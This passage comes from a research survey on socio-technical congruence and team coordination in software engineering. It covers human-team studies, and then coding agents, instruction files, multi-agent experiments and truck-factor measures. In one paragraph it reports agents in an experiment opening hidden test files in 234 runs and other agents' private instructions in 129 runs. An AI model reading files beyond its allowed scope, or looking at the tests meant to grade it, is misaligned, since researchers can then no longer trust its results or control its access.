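| Dependencies | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Code complexity | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |
| Test coverage | 83.8% | 54.4% |

The organizational model had the highest precision (the share of flagged binaries that were failure-prone) and the highest recall (the share of failure-prone binaries that were flagged). Test coverage came close on precision but missed almost half of the failure-prone binaries.

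The result is striking because nobody examined any code to get it. However, the "organizational" label is a little too broad. Edit frequency doesn't measure anything about the organization, and the churn model includes almost the same quantity. Large, central or troublesome binaries probably also have more engineers, whatever the reporting lines. In the researchers' tests, all eight measures helped explain failures, but the comparison is between whole models, so it can't show how much of the advantage comes from the organization chart.

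The eight measures describe how many people were involved, how far apart they sat in the hierarchy, and whether there was a recognizable owner, but not whether the engineers talked to each other. Having many engineers, spread across the hierarchy, with no clear owner could plausibly lead to poor coordination, but also to poor knowledge of the code. On average, 31 engineers worked on each existing binary for Vista, and only two of them had contributed code to the same binary for Windows Server 2003.

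Physical distance did not matter much in the same product. In *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues compared the post-release failures of Vista components built by distributed teams with those of components built by people in one place. The difference was negligible, and it shrank further after they accounted for the number of developers on each binary. The two groups of components also did not differ much in complexity, churn, dependencies or test coverage, so Microsoft had apparently not reserved the easy work for distributed teams.

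Bird and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's development process may have made up for some of the difficulties of distance. This would explain the contrast with Lucent, where a new site and a plan that changed weekly made working at a distance very difficult. The study doesn't contradict congruence, since people in different countries can coordinate well, but it casts doubt on treating a shared site as evidence of coordination, as geographical congruence does.

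### When trouble starts the conversation

Evidence on congruence is mixed outside the two companies Cataldo and Herbsleb studied. Kwan, Schröter and Damian (2011), in *Does Socio-Technical Congruence Have an Effect on Software Build Success?*, studied 151 IBM developers across seven sites who worked on Rational Team Concert, a tool for software teams that they also used. A build assembles the current code into a working program and runs its tests. It can fail if two people's changes don't fit together, which makes it a natural test of coordination.

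In *The Study of Socio-technical Coordination Using A Socio-technical Congruence Model*, Kwan (2011) analysed 191 of the project's builds, of which 131 succeeded. Kwan counted two developers as needing to coordinate if they had changed at least one of the same files for the same build, and as coordinating if they had both commented on the same work item, IBM's term for a task or defect. On average, only a third of the pairs who needed to coordinate had done so.

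Higher congruence was associated with more success in continuous builds, which combine one site's latest changes with stable components from the others. It was associated with more failures in integration builds, which combine the newest components from every site and where one would expect coordination across the organization to matter most. But the integration result is based on only 14 builds, and congruence had no significant effect when Kwan left out its interactions with build type and date.

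Builds at both extremes of coordination succeeded more often than those in between. Of the 32 builds in which no required pair had coordinated, 30 succeeded, as did 26 of the 28 in which every required pair had. The success rate for the rest was only 57% (75 of 131). The most likely explanation is build size. A build with two authors has a single pair, so it can score only zero or one, and small builds rarely break. In Kwan's model, the estimated chance of success fell below 10% when more than 30 authors contributed.

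Kwan also measured the gap between how much communication a pair's shared dependencies required and how much took place. He expected larger gaps to be associated with failed builds, but found that they were associated with successful ones. He suggests that IBM's developers commented when work ran into difficulty, to ask for expertise or warn others, and otherwise saw no need to. If so, builds with more discussion may fail more often because the problems prompted the discussion.

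Open-source bug reports show a similar pattern. Wagstrom and Herbsleb studied 5,800 fixed bugs from ten projects in GNOME, a free desktop environment. Full congruence was associated with a repair time about a third shorter than zero congruence. When they split congruence into its two parts, they found that bugs took less time if the developers had more coordination requirements, and slightly more time if the developers had communicated with more of the people they were supposed to. This was contrary to their expectations, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that talking speeds up the work. Hard bugs probably lead to more discussion. The models explained only 5% to 11% of the variation in repair times, and four-fifths of the bugs had a single developer assigned, so the results are weak evidence either way.

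### Coordination that leaves no message

Results are also weak because developers can coordinate without sending each other anything. IBM's tool notified people when a colleague changed something they were working on, and Kwan thinks this covered much of the coordination that looked missing. *Coordination without discussion?* makes the same point about congruence generally, using the idea of stigmergy, the coordination through shared work that Colfer and Baldwin found in open-source projects. If Chen sees Ana's change to the price format in the repository and adjusts his report, the two files are consistent, but the formula still records a gap.

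*In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence* (Mauerer, Joblin and colleagues, 2021), the largest test of congruence, found no effect. It covered 25 open-source projects, including Hadoop, Spark and Subversion, many with over a decade of history. It split each project's history into three-month periods and counted small patterns. A triangle is two developers who changed the same file and communicated, and a square is two developers who changed two files linked by a dependency and communicated. The study measured congruence by comparing how often these patterns occurred with how often the same patterns occurred without communication.

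Mauerer and colleagues compared the real networks with randomly rewired ones in which everybody kept the same number of connections. The real counts were almost always far from what chance would produce, so developers' communication did have some relation to their work. But how well the two matched had no relation to bugs or to churn, which the researchers treat as a sign of poor quality. They tested 18 combinations of three definitions of dependency (files that changed together, calls and similar links in the code, and similar wording in the comments), three sources for communication (email, issue trackers and both) and two measures of quality. They also checked whether congruence in one period preceded better quality in a later one. Any effect congruence might have was orders of magnitude smaller than those of other factors, and in their view too small for companies to bother optimizing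 it.

This is the best evidence against congruence as a general cause of software quality, and the variety of definitions makes it hard to attribute the result to one bad choice. But Mauerer and colleagues could see only public messages, and open-source contributors are the people most used to coordinating through the code. Their measure also had no equivalent of a shared team, which was the subject of the main failure results at the storage and automotive companies. Both studies could be right if being on the same team prevents some failures, through habits and knowledge built up over years, while exchanging messages about a particular file does very little. The storage company's chat results count against this reading, though they come from one company.

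Clarke, Mitrović and Gilson (2025), in *Improving Software Engineering Team Communication Through Stronger Social Networks*, compared congruence with students' ratings of their teammates' communication. The 77 students worked in ten teams on a two-semester project at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Congruence, based on replies in the teams' public Slack channels, had a non-significant correlation of 0.109 with the share of planned work that a team completed. The students' ratings had a significant correlation of 0.377 with the same measure.

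The team with the highest average congruence, 0.53, completed the fewest features. The team with the lowest, 0.11, spent 602 hours programming in pairs, more than any other team, and pairs talk out loud. The teams were students on a course, so their numbers may not carry over to companies, but the measurement problem does, because a message log can show plenty of coordination where it is poor and almost none where people sit side by side.

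### What correlations can and cannot establish

These researchers compared files, builds, bugs or teams that already differed, and used statistics to adjust for the other differences they could measure. None of them changed how a team communicated to see what effect it had.

That is enough for prediction. If Microsoft can use the organization chart to pick out the Vista binaries that will fail, it can test them harder without knowing why the prediction works. But it isn't enough to show that the shop would have fewer bugs if a manager introduced Ana to Chen. Code that is difficult for its own reasons may draw in many people from many teams and also break more often. The failures and the poor fit would then have a common cause, and introducing Ana to Chen wouldn't reduce the bugs.

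The biases run in different directions, so the results are hard to combine. Difficult code and inexperienced developers could make coordination look more useful than it is. Problems that prompt conversation make it look less useful, or even harmful, as perhaps happened in IBM's integration builds. Unrecorded conversations make any relationship harder to detect. Neither a positive result nor a null result like Mauerer and colleagues' therefore settles whether coordination can prevent failures. The interviews at Lucent, where misunderstandings between teams led to specific faults, are better evidence that poor coordination can cause failures, though not of how often it does.

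An experiment could give better evidence. By 2013, prototype tools such as Tesseract and Ensemble put parts of the congruence approach into practice, but Cataldo and Herbsleb noted that nobody had yet evaluated their effect on coordination. A company could turn on warnings from such tools for a random half of its teams and compare the two groups' defects a year later. If an experiment isn't possible, researchers could study a reorganization that moved people for reasons unrelated to the code, because it would change who talks to whom without changing how hard the work is.

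Even a convincing experiment of this kind would leave half of the accountability question unanswered. These studies measured failures, repair times and broken builds, but not whether anyone could explain a failed change afterwards or whether it was clear who had to. Developers can coordinate well on a change without being able to justify it a year later, and may be able to account for every line without talking to anyone. The closest measure is the Vista study's record of how far down the organization chart an owner can be found, but it concerns a manager's group rather than the individual who maintains the code.

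The studies also assumed that a person listed as changing a file had worked on it. People did write the code in these projects, so the task-assignment matrix was also a rough list of who knew what, and two people on it who talked had something to tell each other. Results about human teams cannot establish how useful congruence is when that assumption fails.

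## How coding agents change who coordinates with whom

The shop's order, payment and report files must be consistent with each other even when agents edit them, so the edits still need coordination. That coordination may now happen inside a single agent's session, in a document, or in messages between agents, where researchers who look only at people's edits and messages would miss it.

### Ana, Ben and Chen with agents

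The shop example, which uses invented numbers, shows how congruence behaves under these conditions. In the original version, Ana edits the order file, Ben the payment file and Chen the report file. Two pairs need to coordinate but only one of them, Ana and Ben, talks, so congruence is 1/2.

Suppose Ana asks an agent to store prices in cents instead of dollars. The agent edits all three files in one session, while Ben and Chen edit nothing. Ana's row in the task-assignment matrix now has a 1 for every file, and the other two rows are empty. No pair of people has a coordination requirement, so congruence is undefined and a researcher would probably leave the case out. The tables also don't show that the work no longer draws on what Ben and Chen know. Ben may know that the payment provider expects dollars, and Chen may know that the finance department copies the monthly total out of his report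 by hand. When they edited those files themselves, each had a reason to hear about the change.

Suppose all three people use agents, and over a few months each person's agent edits all three files. Every cell of the task-assignment matrix is then 1, so each pair's coordination requirement is the sum of all nine cells in the dependency table, or 30 if the history stays as it was. If only Ana and Ben talk, congruence is 1/3.

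| Who edits | Who talks | Pairs that need to coordinate | Congruence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person, one file each | Ana and Ben | 2 | 1/2 |
| Ana's agent, all three files | Ana and Ben | 0 | Undefined |
| Each person's agent, all three files | Ana and Ben | 3 | 1/3 |
| Each person's agent, all three files | All three | 3 | 1 |

The score falls to 1/3 with no change in who talks, as it did when Ben took on the report file himself. It would rise to 1 if the three held a short weekly call, even if none of them had opened the files. Agents also change the dependency table. When an agent edits the payment and report files for the same task, it adds to their count of shared changes, which used to be zero, even if the files are barely related. The calculation assumes that the commits carry Ana's name, so her row may be empty too if the agent commits from its own account.

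When agents do the editing, a measure based on who edits can miss the loss of knowledge like Ben's and Chen's, or show a change where there is none, even though the arithmetic is correct.

### Where the coordination goes

Some coordination moves into private chats with agents. If Ana works out the new price format with an agent, her reasons are in a log that her colleagues don't normally see. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reviewer then has only the code to judge, and that a developer who leaves takes the context with her. Its analysis is conceptual and relies mostly on practitioners' writing. *Mind the Intent Gap* (Tacheny, Mens and Mahmoudi, 2026) adds that if several people each brief their own agent on the same change, they get several versions of it. Merging these by hand brings back the coordination work that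 the agents were supposed to remove.

Teams can also write down what they want before an agent starts. In spec-driven development, the main document is a detailed specification in ordinary language, and agents produce the code and tests from it. GitHub's Spec Kit, a tool for this, has separate stages for the specification, plan and task list. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) argues for a versioned record that links a project's intent to its design commitments, its code and the evidence that it works, because generating code does not by itself give people and agents a shared account of what they are building.

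Agents can also coordinate directly with each other. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) describes the smallest case, in which two agents work for different programmers and may not know each other's instructions. If Ana's agent switches the shop's prices to cents while Chen's agent adds a new sales total, the two requests are complementary, because both need the same price format and neither is enough alone. They would be contradictory if both agents had to rewrite the same function in ways that break when combined, though a careful programmer could still satisfy both requests.

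Unlike a conversation over lunch, all of these channels except the private chat leave a record that others can read later. But somebody has to know that a fact matters before putting it in a specification, and the two co-workers at Lucent discovered only by accident that their ideas about the chip contradicted each other.

### Do instruction files match the code?

A coding agent starts each session with no memory of the project. Developers make up for this with instruction files, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the harness loads each time. These files provide some of the information a developer would otherwise get from an experienced colleague. They typically list the main folders and their contents, and some add rules about which parts of the code may use which others. In one survey of 2,303 such files, 68.1% described the system's architecture.

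*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) compared 3,602 instruction files from 3,346 open-source projects with the code. The files made 41,090 statements about where a folder or file is. A program couldn't find 5.3% of these paths, but many of those were examples or text the program had misread. After checking a sample by hand, Ghimire and Damian estimate that about 2.2% of the statements were wrong, similar to the 3.5% in the same projects' README files, which are written for people. When a change to the code made a correct statement out of date, developers or their agents fixed it in 61% of cases, usually in the same commit as the change.

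The rules were less reliable. Ghimire and Damian found 184 rules that a program could check, all about which parts of the code may import (load and use) which others. Of these, 33 (18%) were already broken when they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. The true share is probably higher, because Ghimire and Damian also found violations of 5 of 40 rules that had seemed to hold. In 26 of the 33 cases, every offending import was older than the project's first instruction file. One file bans an interface library that the team was removing, although 132 imports still used it. Many of these rules seem to describe the design a team wants, but are not marked as goals. Ghimire and Damian point out that a newcomer who found a hundred exceptions to a rule would ask a colleague, whereas an agent has the rule and the exceptions in front of it.

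It is unclear whether agents break such rules more often than people do. Among later commits that could have broken one, 5 of the 1,728 with signs of agent involvement did (0.29%), compared with 9 of the other 5,752 (0.16%). With so few violations, the difference could easily be due to chance.

For coordination, the small number of rules may matter more than their accuracy. The 184 rules came from only 115 of the 3,346 projects. Even where such rules exist, they can be accurate and still omit the dependency that causes a failure. They wouldn't help with the shop's prices, for example, because the report reads the prices from a database and neither file imports the other.

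### When agents divide the work

Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded how teams of agents coordinated in 1,902 runs on small, artificial Python tasks. All the agents ran in Claude Code with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one experiment, each team had to piece together the specification of an order-processing function from four parts divided among the agents. In the other, the agents built a processing chain, and each agent's instructions covered only its own steps and named the preceding step. The main experiments used one to eight agents. The logs included every message and nearly all use of shared files, and each run's success was measured by a fixed set of tests.

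On the divided specification, messages rose from about 6 per run with two agents to 71 with eight. Much of this increase was an early round of introductions, though growth this steep would also be expected if every agent had to talk to every other. On a sixteen-step chain, teams of eight and of sixteen both sent about 47 messages, because the larger teams mostly addressed everyone at once. Requiring teams to coordinate through shared files cut the text the models generated by about 42% for eight agents on the divided specification, but raised it by about 10% on the chain, where most of the work already passed through files. Naming one agent coordinator in its prompt made no reliable difference to success, and the agents didn't send more of their messages through it.

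One chain of eight steps calculated invoices. Teams of two and of four agents succeeded in nine runs out of ten. Teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed all ten, always over whether to round at every step or once at the end. The specification settled this in two separate instructions. The tax step was to pass its figure on unrounded, and the final invoice step was to round everything once. One agent handled both steps in the smaller teams, but in the teams of eight they went to different agents, and neither was in charge of the boundary between them. The transcripts show that the agents discussed rounding in all ten failed runs but never agreed.

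This resembles the interface failures at Lucent, except that people there had often not talked to each other, while here the agents did talk and it did not help. Still, this is one invented task, run ten times at that team size. In many of the main runs, agents opened files that the researchers had not meant them to see, including the hidden tests in 234 runs. Opening these files can't easily explain ten failures, and the findings about coordinators and shared files held up in 244 further runs where dummy files replaced the real ones. In 129 of the main runs, an agent opened another agent's private instructions, which is also a way to coordinate without leaving a message.

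In that experiment, the team as a whole had the necessary information. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) removed information from the specification. In 51 tasks, two agents that could not communicate each wrote half the functions of one Python class, a unit of code whose functions share the same data. To imitate programmers with different habits, the prompts told one agent always to store data as lists and the other always to use dictionaries, which look items up by a key. The four versions of the specification ranged from full descriptions with examples to little more than the functions' names and inputs.

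| | Full specification | Barest specification |
|---|---|---|
| One agent writes the whole class | 89% of tests passed | 56% |
| Two agents write half each | 58% | 25% |

Part of the gap arose because the single agent could see how the class sets up its data and the pair could not. When both agents in the pair could see it, they still passed about 16 percentage points fewer tests than the single agent. In a follow-up experiment, another agent combined the two halves and passed 89% of the tests with the full specification and 53% with the barest one. Giving it a list of the conflicts between the halves made no difference with the barest specification and slightly lowered the score with the full one. One agent with the full specification does equally well from scratch, so the merging agent may have rewritten the class. The result is better evidence about the value of having all the information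 in one place than about merging.

The size of these gaps will not carry over to everyday work. The prompts deliberately set the two agents against each other, and the models date from 2025. Each agent also wrote its half in a single response and could not run tests or read the other half, as an agent in a modern harness can. But independent writers who lack a shared decision will sometimes choose differently, and somebody still has to make that decision even when the models are better.

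### Conway's law with agents included

If coordination runs partly through agents, researchers need to measure those channels as well as human ones. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, propose a way to do this, which they call the augmented Conway hypothesis. It uses four graphs, or networks of dots and lines, which one could draw for the shop as follows:

| Graph | What a line stands for | In the shop |
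|---|---|---|
| Human communication | People communicating | Ana and Ben talk |
| Agent delegation | Work handed to an agent | Ana gives one agent the order file and another the report file |
| Context dependency | Work that relies on a particular fact or document | Both agents rely on a note that prices are in cents |
| Software dependency | Parts of the code that depend on each other or change together | The report file reads prices that the order file stores |

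The dots represent different things in each graph, so researchers would first have to translate them into the same units, such as tasks or modules. Where a software dependency requires two units to coordinate, researchers would then check whether any of the other three graphs has a path between them. The hypothesis is that agent delegation and context dependency help explain outcomes such as rework, integration conflicts and defects, beyond what human communication explains.

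Wang and Liu's running example is a shop that splits the order status "cancelled" in two to distinguish customers who cancel from those whose payment times out. An agent working on the server uses the new meaning, while another working on the code that customers' apps rely on still uses the old one. Each change is correct by itself, but the combination is wrong. A delegation graph could show both agents working for the same person and no sign of a problem. Only the context graph would show that they rely on different versions of the same decision.

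Wang and Liu present the hypothesis as theory, without data. They describe how it could be tested, but nobody appears to have done so yet. Testing it will be hard for the same reason that congruence was hard to interpret. A difficult change is likely to involve more agents, more updated context and more defects all at once. Agents' communication also varies between runs. Destefanis and Aste collected data on the same configurations twice with the same model, and on the divided specification the number of messages differed significantly in 13 of 27 comparisons, once by a factor of fifteen. A graph drawn from one run may therefore be a poor guide to how that team of agents usually works.

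Even if the four graphs fit together perfectly, there might be nobody who can answer for the result. Wang and Liu therefore deal separately with responsibility topology, their term for who has the authority to accept a change's remaining risk.

### One engineer instead of four

The simplest way to avoid coordination between developers is to assign a project to one person. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes how Itaú Unibanco, one of the largest private banks in Latin America, tried this in August and September 2025. The bank had planned for four people to spend six three-week sprints building a platform where people without an account at the bank could sign documents digitally. One engineer, with over eight years' experience, including four at the bank, delivered all five features in three sprints.

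The engineer used four agents. One, built on the bank's own platform, helped turn business needs into requirements. Devin read all nine of the project's repositories and drafted the specifications. In a separate role, Devin wrote routine code, such as infrastructure, without supervision. GitHub Copilot wrote the business rules, and the engineer reviewed each piece.

The engineer accepted 90% of the generated code at first review without structural changes. All 113 integration tests passed, as the bank's pipeline requires before it releases a feature. The project recorded one defect after validation and none after release.

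Vilas Boas and colleagues attribute much of the time saved to fewer handoffs. In a normal squad, a question that passes from product to architecture or security has to wait for a meeting, and the answer can take days. The engineer could settle such questions with agents in minutes. The project removed coordination inside the squad, but lead time stayed between 15 and 20 days because features still had to wait for validation windows, accessibility sign-offs and other teams. The one defect was an accessibility bug found during the second sprint, when the project had manual accessibility sign-offs but no automated checks.

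Undocumented behaviour in older systems was the most frequent cause of rework. When the specification left out such behaviour, the generated code broke it, and fixing this took more work than writing a complete specification would have. The engineer could judge the agents' work partly because of years spent at the bank.

This is one project, and no four-person team built the same thing for comparison. The six sprints were a plan, which may have allowed too much time. Several of the authors work for the bank, and the engineer collected the data. The authors acknowledge that the main weakness is that nobody would have the whole product in mind if the engineer were absent or resigned. They would prefer two engineers who review each other's direction of the agents, plus a part-time product strategist, but they haven't tested this.

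### Agreeing on a change before the agents build it

Tacheny and colleagues try to keep several people involved while only one of them directs the agents that write the code. They use "intent gap" for the difference between a team's intent (what it has agreed it wants) and its stated intent (what it has written down). The gap seldom did much harm when a developer with a thin description of a task could remember earlier discussions or ask a colleague. An agent can ask only the person prompting it, who may not know the answer, and it often guesses and returns something that looks complete.

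Their method, Collaborative Agentic Intent Alignment (CAIA), gives each change a small team. One person, the Change Master, is responsible for the written intent. Others, called Leads, each represent a discipline such as architecture, business or quality. The work then goes through seven steps:

1. The person in charge of the project describes the change and why it matters.
2. Some Leads analyse it from the point of view of their disciplines.
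3. Other Leads, who took no part in the analysis, review it and write down their verdicts before anybody meets, so that they don't influence each other.
4. The team meets to settle the open questions, and the Change Master decides whether to go ahead. A Lead who rejects the change has no veto.
5. The Change Master directs an agent that makes the change. If the text leaves a decision open, the agent is supposed to ask instead of guessing.
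6. The team checks the result against the written intent, and can go back to any earlier step.
7. An agent proposes updates to a knowledge base that records the decisions and the reasons for them, and the Change Master reviews these.

Only the Change Master may operate the agents that change the product or propose updates to the knowledge base. The others can use agents to help them think, but the resulting ideas count only once a person has written them into the shared text. The rule exists because several people briefing several agents would produce conflicting results. It also gives every boundary within a change an owner, which the eight-agent invoice teams lacked.

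In the shop, Ana might be the Change Master, with Ben and Chen as Leads. Chen could then mention the finance department before any agent changed the prices. Congruence would still be undefined whether Ben and Chen had spent an afternoon on the change or had never heard of it, because only Ana's agent edited anything.

Ni2, a company of about 50 people where Tacheny works, has used the method since early 2026. By the time of writing, about ten employees had opened 19 changes, some of them unfinished, and most of these employees described the method positively. This is evidence that people can work this way, but not that the method prevents errors. Each change also takes several people's time, which agents were meant to save, and teams would have to agree to work this way. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) surveyed practitioners for *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*.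 They found that developers still keep accountability with people but have quite different ideas of what collaborating with an agent means. They expect these differences to cause friction in teams.

### Fewer people or fewer conversations

One could read these studies as a case for putting fewer people on each change, because assumptions can get lost between two people or two agents. The invoice chain worked when one agent had the whole rounding rule and failed when two agents each had half. A single agent did better than a pair at every level of specification. The bank's engineer delivered sooner without having to wait for anyone in the squad. Conversations between people were not that dependable either. At IBM, only about a third of the pairs who needed to coordinate had commented on the same task, and the largest study of congruence found no relation between communication and bugs.

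The opposing view is that conversations between developers also revealed conflicts nobody had written down. Tacheny and colleagues say that in agile teams "colleagues closed the gaps in conversation", and that these colleagues are missing when one person talks to an agent. This argument is based on how teams used to work. The best evidence for it is still the Lucent study and the undocumented rules that caused rework at the bank. Nobody has counted the conflicts missed because a conversation didn't happen.

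It isn't clear that people are talking less. *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026) surveyed 152 people in software teams. Some described a decline, including an engineer who wrote that "most of us reach for the AI first before a teammate". But across the whole sample, AI adoption was associated with more interaction around people's specialisms and had no clear association with interaction for coordination. The answers were self-reported, collected at one point in time, and about AI in general rather than coding agents. Teams that talk a lot may also be better at adopting new tools. The results do count against the idea that agents make people talk less in every team. But the amount of talk may matter less than whether the right two people still have a reason to talk. For example, Ana and Chen could chat every day without mentioning the price format.

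The two views are partly about different failures. An agent that reads all the code and the specification is a good way to find a conflict with a fact recorded there, and probably a better one than relying on Ana and Chen, who weren't talking. But it can't find a fact that only Chen knows by reading. In the controlled experiments, the researchers had fixed the right answer in advance and written tests for it, so the results can't show what happens when part of the answer is unwritten. The bank's project involved unwritten rules, and it relied on an engineer who already knew many of them. The evidence therefore favours fewer people for changes whose dependencies are written down and whose driver knows the system well. For other changes, a second knowledgeable person seems worth the delay, although nobody has measured how much such a person catches.

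A company could test whether consulting maintainers prevents faults by letting one person and an agent handle a random half of its changes alone, and requiring a short discussion with the maintainers of the affected files for the rest. For every fault that appeared after release, it would then ask whether somebody in the organization had already known the fact that would have prevented it. Tacheny and colleagues are preparing an experiment in which student groups either follow the researchers' method or build as they like, and will compare how closely the results match the intended changes. The experiment should show whether the method helps a group agree on what it wants. It is less likely to show the value of consulting experienced maintainers, because students who have just received a piece of software don't have years of unwritten knowledge about it.

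## Who understands code written by agents

Chen knows that the finance department copies the monthly total out of his report by hand, but no file in the shop's repository mentions it. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that this kind of knowledge is the main product of programming. He called it the theory of the program and regarded the code and its documentation as secondary.

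### Programming as theory building

Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's sense, people have a theory of an activity if they can do it well, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece of code deals with and why the code is the way it is, and can see how a new demand would fit the existing design. In Bovens's account of accountability, a forum asks an actor for much of the same explanation and justification.

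In one of Naur's two cases, one group of programmers wanted to extend another group's compiler to a larger programming language. They had the annotated code, written design discussions and the original group's personal advice. Even so, they several times proposed patches that made no use of facilities already in the compiler, though the documentation discussed these at length. The original programmers saw the problem at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original group's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but the additions had made it ineffective.

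The other case is a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories. The producer's own programmers had worked on it for years and found faults almost entirely from memory and the annotated code. The programmers who ran individual installations had the documentation and full guidance, but regularly got stuck on problems that the producer's programmers could easily solve.

Naur knew these cases from his own work or from people involved, and he measured nothing. They support the modest claim that good documentation can fail to pass on a design. Naur also made the stronger claim that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, though the program may still run and be useful. He argued that a new team can't rebuild the theory from the documentation alone, and he preferred that the team discard the old code and solve the problem afresh.

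### Estimating understanding from authorship

A manager can't easily see who has the theory of a system, but she can look up who wrote it. The best-known measure that relies on this is the truck factor (or bus factor), the smallest number of developers whose departure would leave a project without people who know its code. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, automated the calculation. Their program first gives each developer a degree of authorship (DOA) for each file:

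DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer made to it, and AC is the number that everybody else made. The weights come from earlier experiments. Creating a file raises the score nearly as much as seven later changes. Each change by someone else lowers the score, but by less than the one before. A developer counts as an author if her score is at least 3.293 and above 75% of the highest score for that file.

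Suppose Ana created the shop's order file and has changed it ten times since, while Ben has changed it four times. Ana scores 5.51 and Ben 3.18. Ben's score is below the minimum and only 58% of Ana's, so only Ana counts as an author of the file. With nine changes instead of four, Ben would count as an author too.

The program then removes the developer who is an author of the most files, and keeps removing developers until fewer than half the files have an author left. The truck factor is the number it removed. If the shop has ten files, of which Ana alone is the author of four, Ben of three and Chen of three, the calculation runs as follows:

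| Developers left | Files with an author left |
|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Chen | 10 of 10 |
| Ben, Chen | 6 of 10 |
| Chen | 3 of 10 |

Coverage drops below half when the second developer goes, so the truck factor is 2.

Among 133 popular GitHub projects, 65% had a truck factor of 1 (45 projects) or 2 (42 projects). Linux had the highest, at 57. The score depends heavily on which files are counted. Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, scored 250 with its thousands of installation recipes and 2 without them.

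Avelino and colleagues also asked the projects' developers about the results, and analysed replies from 62 projects. Among those who answered clearly, 84% agreed at least partly with the list of main developers. Only 53% agreed at least partly that the project would be in trouble without them, and most of those who disagreed thought that others could take over. One project had already lost its only truck-factor author and was doing fine. A developer there credited this to comprehensive documentation and colleagues who were ready to teach newcomers.

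Several related measures use similar records. Fritz, Murphy and colleagues (2013), in *Degree-of-Knowledge*, modelled who knows which parts of the code. An earlier *Degree-of-Knowledge* report describes a score that combines authorship with interaction data, which a tool collects while the developer works. Rigby and colleagues (2016) estimated how much knowledge projects lose when developers leave, with case studies of Google Chrome and a project at Avaya, a telecommunications company. Jabrayilzade and Tüzün (2022), in *Bus Factor In Practice*, added code review and meeting data to the commit history, and their estimates were slightly better than those of Avelino and colleagues.

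### When a merge no longer implies understanding

All of these measures depend, wholly or partly, on the assumption that a developer who wrote a piece of code understands it. Brett Wheeler, an independent researcher, calls this the authorship inference in *The Substrate Collapse* (2026). Wheeler argues that the assumption was workable because code generally entered a repository only if a person wrote it, and writing it usually forced her to work out what it should do. When an agent writes the code, a person may only merge it, and the record may carry her name whether she studied the change, skimmed it or never opened it.

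The shop's truck factor can be misleading when agents write the code. If Ana, Ben and Chen each have agents change all ten files many times under the developers' names, each developer becomes an author of every file, and the program has to remove all three before coverage drops. The truck factor rises from 2 to 3, even if none of them has read any of the new code. If a single agent creates all ten files and commits from its own account, the truck factor is 1, and the program counts the agent as the developer whose departure would endanger the project.

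Wheeler thinks a company can't find out who understands its code by weighting the commit record, for example by counting a commit for more if somebody reviewed it at length, ignoring lines that an agent wrote, or discounting changes that people merged too fast to have read. In Wheeler's view, the record doesn't contain that information. A developer may know a module thoroughly without ever having edited it, and know nothing about another that she merged. A replacement for the record would have to test whether people can, for example, predict how the system will behave on new inputs, find the place to make a change, or reconstruct the reason for a design decision. Wheeler deliberately doesn't propose one.

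Wheeler claims more than the argument proves. Wheeler is right that after a merge any record is compatible with any degree of understanding. But that was also true before agents, since developers could paste in code they had never understood, and Wheeler concedes that inferring understanding from the record was already imperfect. A record only has to correlate with understanding to serve as a proxy for it, and whether that correlation has disappeared has to be measured.

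It is also unclear how strong the link between writing code and understanding it used to be. The 84% agreement in Avelino and colleagues' survey was about who the main developers were, and nobody tested whether those developers understood the code. Some respondents disagreed with the list because automatically generated code had distorted it, ten years before agents made such code common. One developer of the Clojure programming language remarked that the original author of old code has to approach it afresh. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, reviewed 95 earlier experiments on code comprehension and found none that tested participants on code they had written themselves. Some other research, on students and on developers' memory, had done so, but there was little direct testing of the truck factor's assumption that developers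 understand the code they wrote.

### Comprehension debt and its other names

Comprehension debt, the gap between the code an organization runs and the code its people understand, has at least two other names. Margaret-Anne Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, prefers "cognitive debt", meaning a team's loss of shared understanding over time. Others use that term for one person's poor grasp of a system, or even for reduced mental engagement. Sankaranarayanan, whose experiment appears below, writes of "epistemic debt". All three terms are modelled on "technical debt", the extra work that hastily written code causes later.

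Storey describes a student team in an entrepreneurship course that, by week eight, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code. When Storey questioned them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. They also hadn't written the reasons down, which Storey calls intent debt.

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 blog posts, articles and other practitioner sources. Practitioners reported that code was harder to maintain and debug, and that knowledge was scattered across the team. They recommended making smaller changes, writing down the reasons for design decisions, and using "comprehension gates", which require developers to show that they understand a change before it is merged. The review doesn't estimate how common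 these problems are.

Its working definition of the debt is useful because it compares what a team understands with what it needs to understand for its work. Under this definition, a team doesn't have to understand every line, and as Storey also points out, nobody on a large project ever did. The shop is in trouble only if it needs a fact about the payment file that neither Ben nor anyone else can supply.

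### Experiments on people's understanding of code

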